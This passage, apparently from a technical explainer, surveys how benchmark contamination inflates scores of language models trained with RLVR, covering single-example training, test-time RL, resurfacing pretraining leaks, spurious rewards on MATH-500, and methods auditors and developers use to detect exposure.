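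In the most extreme case, RLVR uses a single problem. For *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every training batch with copies of one question about wind pressure on a sail. The dataset listed the answer as 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts and 12.7 in 57.8%. Accuracy on the problem approached 100% in fewer than 100 steps, so the model had presumably learned to give the listed answer instead of the more accurate one. A pass/fail reward can therefore teach a model the answer to a particular test item without showing it a worked solution.

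That took 1,024 rollouts of the same problem at every step. With a pool of 1,209 problems, training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, or roughly 200 passes through the pool. A leaked problem in a large pool gets far fewer rollouts than the sail problem did.

In another run, RLVR on a different single problem raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute part of such gains to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. A large rise after RLVR on test problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorised them.

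In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test problems without using the true answers. The model answered each problem many times and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. A separate run on MATH-500 that used the true answers followed nearly the same curve. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on others, so the gains were partly general.

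The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 73.0% on MATH-500 after training on MATH-500 itself, about the same as after training on that single problem. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the similarity suggests that exposure to the test problems contributed little to the rise.

Format is a less likely explanation for models that have already learned to reason at length. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of about five problems out of 30. Zuo and colleagues did not train a matching model on other problems for the same time, so we don't know how much of the gain came from exposure. When they trained the 1.5B model on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, accuracy rose more on the easiest level (45.4 points) than on the hardest (16.8 points).

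### Earlier leaks that resurface

RLVR on clean problems can also inflate a score if the test leaked into earlier training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. For one version of each model, the first two billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a set of programming exercises. They then applied either SFT or GRPO to both versions, using only the benchmarks' separate training problems.

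The leak raised scores at first, but after another 23 billion clean tokens the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. SFT and GRPO then reopened the gap to more than two points in every reported case but one, and to four points in the smallest model. SFT usually widened it more than GRPO did.

These gaps are small relative to their uncertainty. For two models with about 50% accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points for the difference, and that interval leaves out variation between training runs. No single gap is large enough to establish a resurfacing leak, so the evidence for one comes mainly from the agreement between models.

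After SFT, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests, but after GRPO they also gained a smaller advantage on HumanEval and GSMPlus (altered GSM8K problems), which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turned the leaked material into more general skill. They also suspect that the leaked text helped because it was high-quality and used the same prompt as the evaluation.

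Later training does not always restore a leak's effect on the test score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that SFT on a benchmark's training problems could lower the test score by overwriting memorised test problems. Its models had at most 344 million parameters, fewer than any in Kocyigit and Yildirim's study, and it tested competition mathematics. Differences in model size and subject could both explain why the two studies' results differ.

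### Wrong rewards on MATH-500

Several teams had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when RLVR rewarded random or incorrect answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had memorized the problems during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. The table gives the results in percent.

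| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. Mathematical skill can hardly explain correct answers to questions whose endings the model was not given. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in other Qwen models. Success on the completion test is strong evidence of a leak, but the test would probably miss problems the model saw only during RLVR, because RLVR does not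 train a model to reproduce the wording of a question.

The evidence that this leak caused the gains from wrong rewards is less direct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards gave no reliable gain. But long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in ways besides being new, and these runs gave partial credit for near misses instead of using a pass/fail reward.

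Clipping may explain how a random reward can have a consistent effect. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues, clipping tends to lower a token's probability after it rises by more than 20% and raise it after a similar fall. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so clipping can only raise its probability. Tokens that the model already strongly prefers therefore become more likely. On MATH-500 these tokens often belong to correct answers, so this would raise accuracy.

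This mechanism would work for any answer a model already favours, whether from memory or skill. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes the unusual results to how well a model fits a task before RLVR begins. That explanation overlaps with contamination, since a leak is one way for a model to fit a task well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappeared when they tested the original model without the chat format that had been lowering its score.

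In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in token probabilities and inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell, but its perplexity on the full text of problem and answer rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. Training could therefore make a likelihood-based detector rate the same leaked problem as more or less likely to be contaminated, depending on which tokens it scores.

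Yan and colleagues traced answer recall to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons there, they could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated benchmarks. However, when testing the model's internals, they counted a problem as leaked if the model failed it before RLVR and solved it afterwards, so the leaked group may include problems on which the model only learned to format its answer.

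### Newer and altered problems

Auditors can check a score without token probabilities by testing the model on problems written after all its training, including RLVR, ended. A good result shows that the model can solve such problems without having trained on them. In their RL-MIA benchmark, Tao and colleagues put AIME 2025 into the RLVR data of models whose pretraining was already over, so comparing the exam date with the end of pretraining would have missed the exposure.

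New problems may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the old ones leaked. The auditor can correct for difficulty by testing a similar model that is believed to be clean. Suppose the suspect model scores 80% on old problems and 65% on new ones, while the comparison model scores 70% and 62%. The suspect model's score falls by 15 points and the comparison model's by 8, which leaves 7 points that difficulty does not explain.

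A precise estimate requires many problems. With 30 problems in each set, one attempt at each and accuracy near 60%, the standard error of the 7-point excess is about 18 points. With 500 in each set, it is 4.4 points. These figures hold if the four scores are independent. The error is smaller if both models tend to fail on the same problems.

The comparison also requires identical test conditions. When Tu and colleagues re-ran published models under one protocol, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 instead of the reported 46.7%. They note that random seeds and sampling settings can move AIME scores by three to five points. The comparison can also be unreliable if the test leaked into the comparison model's training data or if that model is better suited to one of the two sets.

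An auditor can avoid some of the difficulty of finding a fair new test set by changing the numbers, requirements or starting code in old problems and comparing the scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points on modified versions of benchmark tasks. Such drops show that some of the ability on the original tasks did not carry over, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Here too, a clean comparison model would help separate the effect of exposure from that of added difficulty.

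A small drop in score on altered problems is weak evidence that RLVR did not use the original problems. If RLVR taught the model a method for solving a problem, the method may still work after the numbers change. For example, the GRPO models of Kocyigit and Yildirim kept some of their advantage on GSMPlus. Altered problems are better for detecting a memorised answer, such as 12.8 for the sail problem.

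*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes base models that reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This is much stronger evidence of exposure than a drop in accuracy. The paper found early signs that post-trained models could recall hidden tests, which a benchmark uses to grade a model's programs but does not show to the model. RLVR is one possible cause, because a model can learn what hidden tests require from a reward based on them, even if it never processes their text.

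### Searching the data and comparing checkpoints

If a developer publishes its RLVR problems, an auditor can search them for test items. A match proves that the item was in the pool and identifies the stage of training, which a detector's score cannot do. The item may still have had no effect on the model, since a problem the model always or never solves produces no reward gradient. The search can miss paraphrases and translations, and it covers only the data the developer chose to publish.

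Tu and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that developers should search their pretraining and fine-tuning data, where available, for exact and approximate matches, test whether the model can complete truncated problems, and report results on at least one test set that shows no sign of memorisation. Developers should also treat scores on contaminated benchmarks as measures of memory instead of as primary evidence of reasoning, under this proposal.

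Wang and colleagues call for developers to release more intermediate checkpoints. With checkpoints from just before and after RLVR, an auditor can see whether accuracy rose more on suspect problems than on similar new ones. An unusually large rise would be evidence of exposure, but the exposure may have happened before RLVR. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, a leak during pretraining raised the score temporarily. The effect was barely visible by the end of pretraining, but it reappeared after GRPO on clean data. An auditor who compared only the checkpoints from before and after RLVR could wrongly blame the RLVR data. A checkpoint from soon after the leak would have shown the earlier rise.

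### What a negative likelihood result rules out

The value of a negative result depends on how often the detector would have flagged a leaked item. Suppose an auditor initially thinks that an item is as likely to have leaked as not, and uses a threshold that flags 5% of non-members. If the detector does not flag the item, the remaining chance of a leak is

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TPR}}{(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + 0.95}$$

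where TPR is the share of members flagged at that threshold. The table applies this formula to AUROCs from earlier sections, again assuming that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

| Where the item entered | Text scored | AUROC | Chance of a leak after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, ReCaLL's best average on MIMIR | Original text | 0.57 | 49% |
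| Mid-training, OLMo 3 7B after all later stages | Original problem | 0.97 | 14% |
| SFT, before GRPO | Model's own answers | 0.755 | 44% |
| SFT, after GRPO | Model's own answers | 0.613 | 48% |
| RLVR, GSM8K test by Tao and colleagues | Model's own answers | 0.52 | 50% |

For pretraining, a negative result is very weak evidence that a text was absent if the model may have processed it only once. It is stronger evidence against repeated exposure late in training, provided the auditor has the original text and has tested the detector on texts known to be in a similar model's training data. The OLMo result meets both conditions.

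A negative result is modest evidence against a leak during SFT if the auditor can test the model before RLVR. It is weaker evidence after RLVR, and a very large SFT dataset can hide the leak even without RLVR. For exposure during RLVR itself, a negative result is almost no evidence. The same holds for the loss on a reference solution, which detected exposure no better than chance in the MATH-500 test. Detectors made for RLVR can do better, but their accuracy varies too much between models for a negative result to rule out exposure.

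### What developers report

Some developers use dates to argue that a test is clean. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on Claude Opus 4.8, considers contamination ruled out for the 2026 US mathematical olympiad because the exam opened on March 21, after the model's training data cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated May 28, about ten weeks after the exam opened. The argument holds if the cutoff applies to SFT and RLVR problems as well as to pretraining text. If it applies only to pretraining, there was time for the model to be exposed to the exam later, though the dates are no evidence that it was.

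*Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes filters that remove benchmark material from the training corpus, but states that some leakage is inevitable. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each repair with the reference repair and score it for signs of memorisation. This can catch a model that reproduces a published solution. It is less suited to detecting exposure during RLVR, which can reward any repair that passes the tests, even one that looks nothing like the reference.

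Corpus filters and cutoff dates therefore help show whether a model saw test problems during RLVR only if the developer applies them to the RLVR problems too. The developer could settle much of the doubt by reporting in the system card when it last added problems to the RLVR pool, whether it searched that pool for the reported benchmarks, and whether the search covered paraphrases as well as exact copies.
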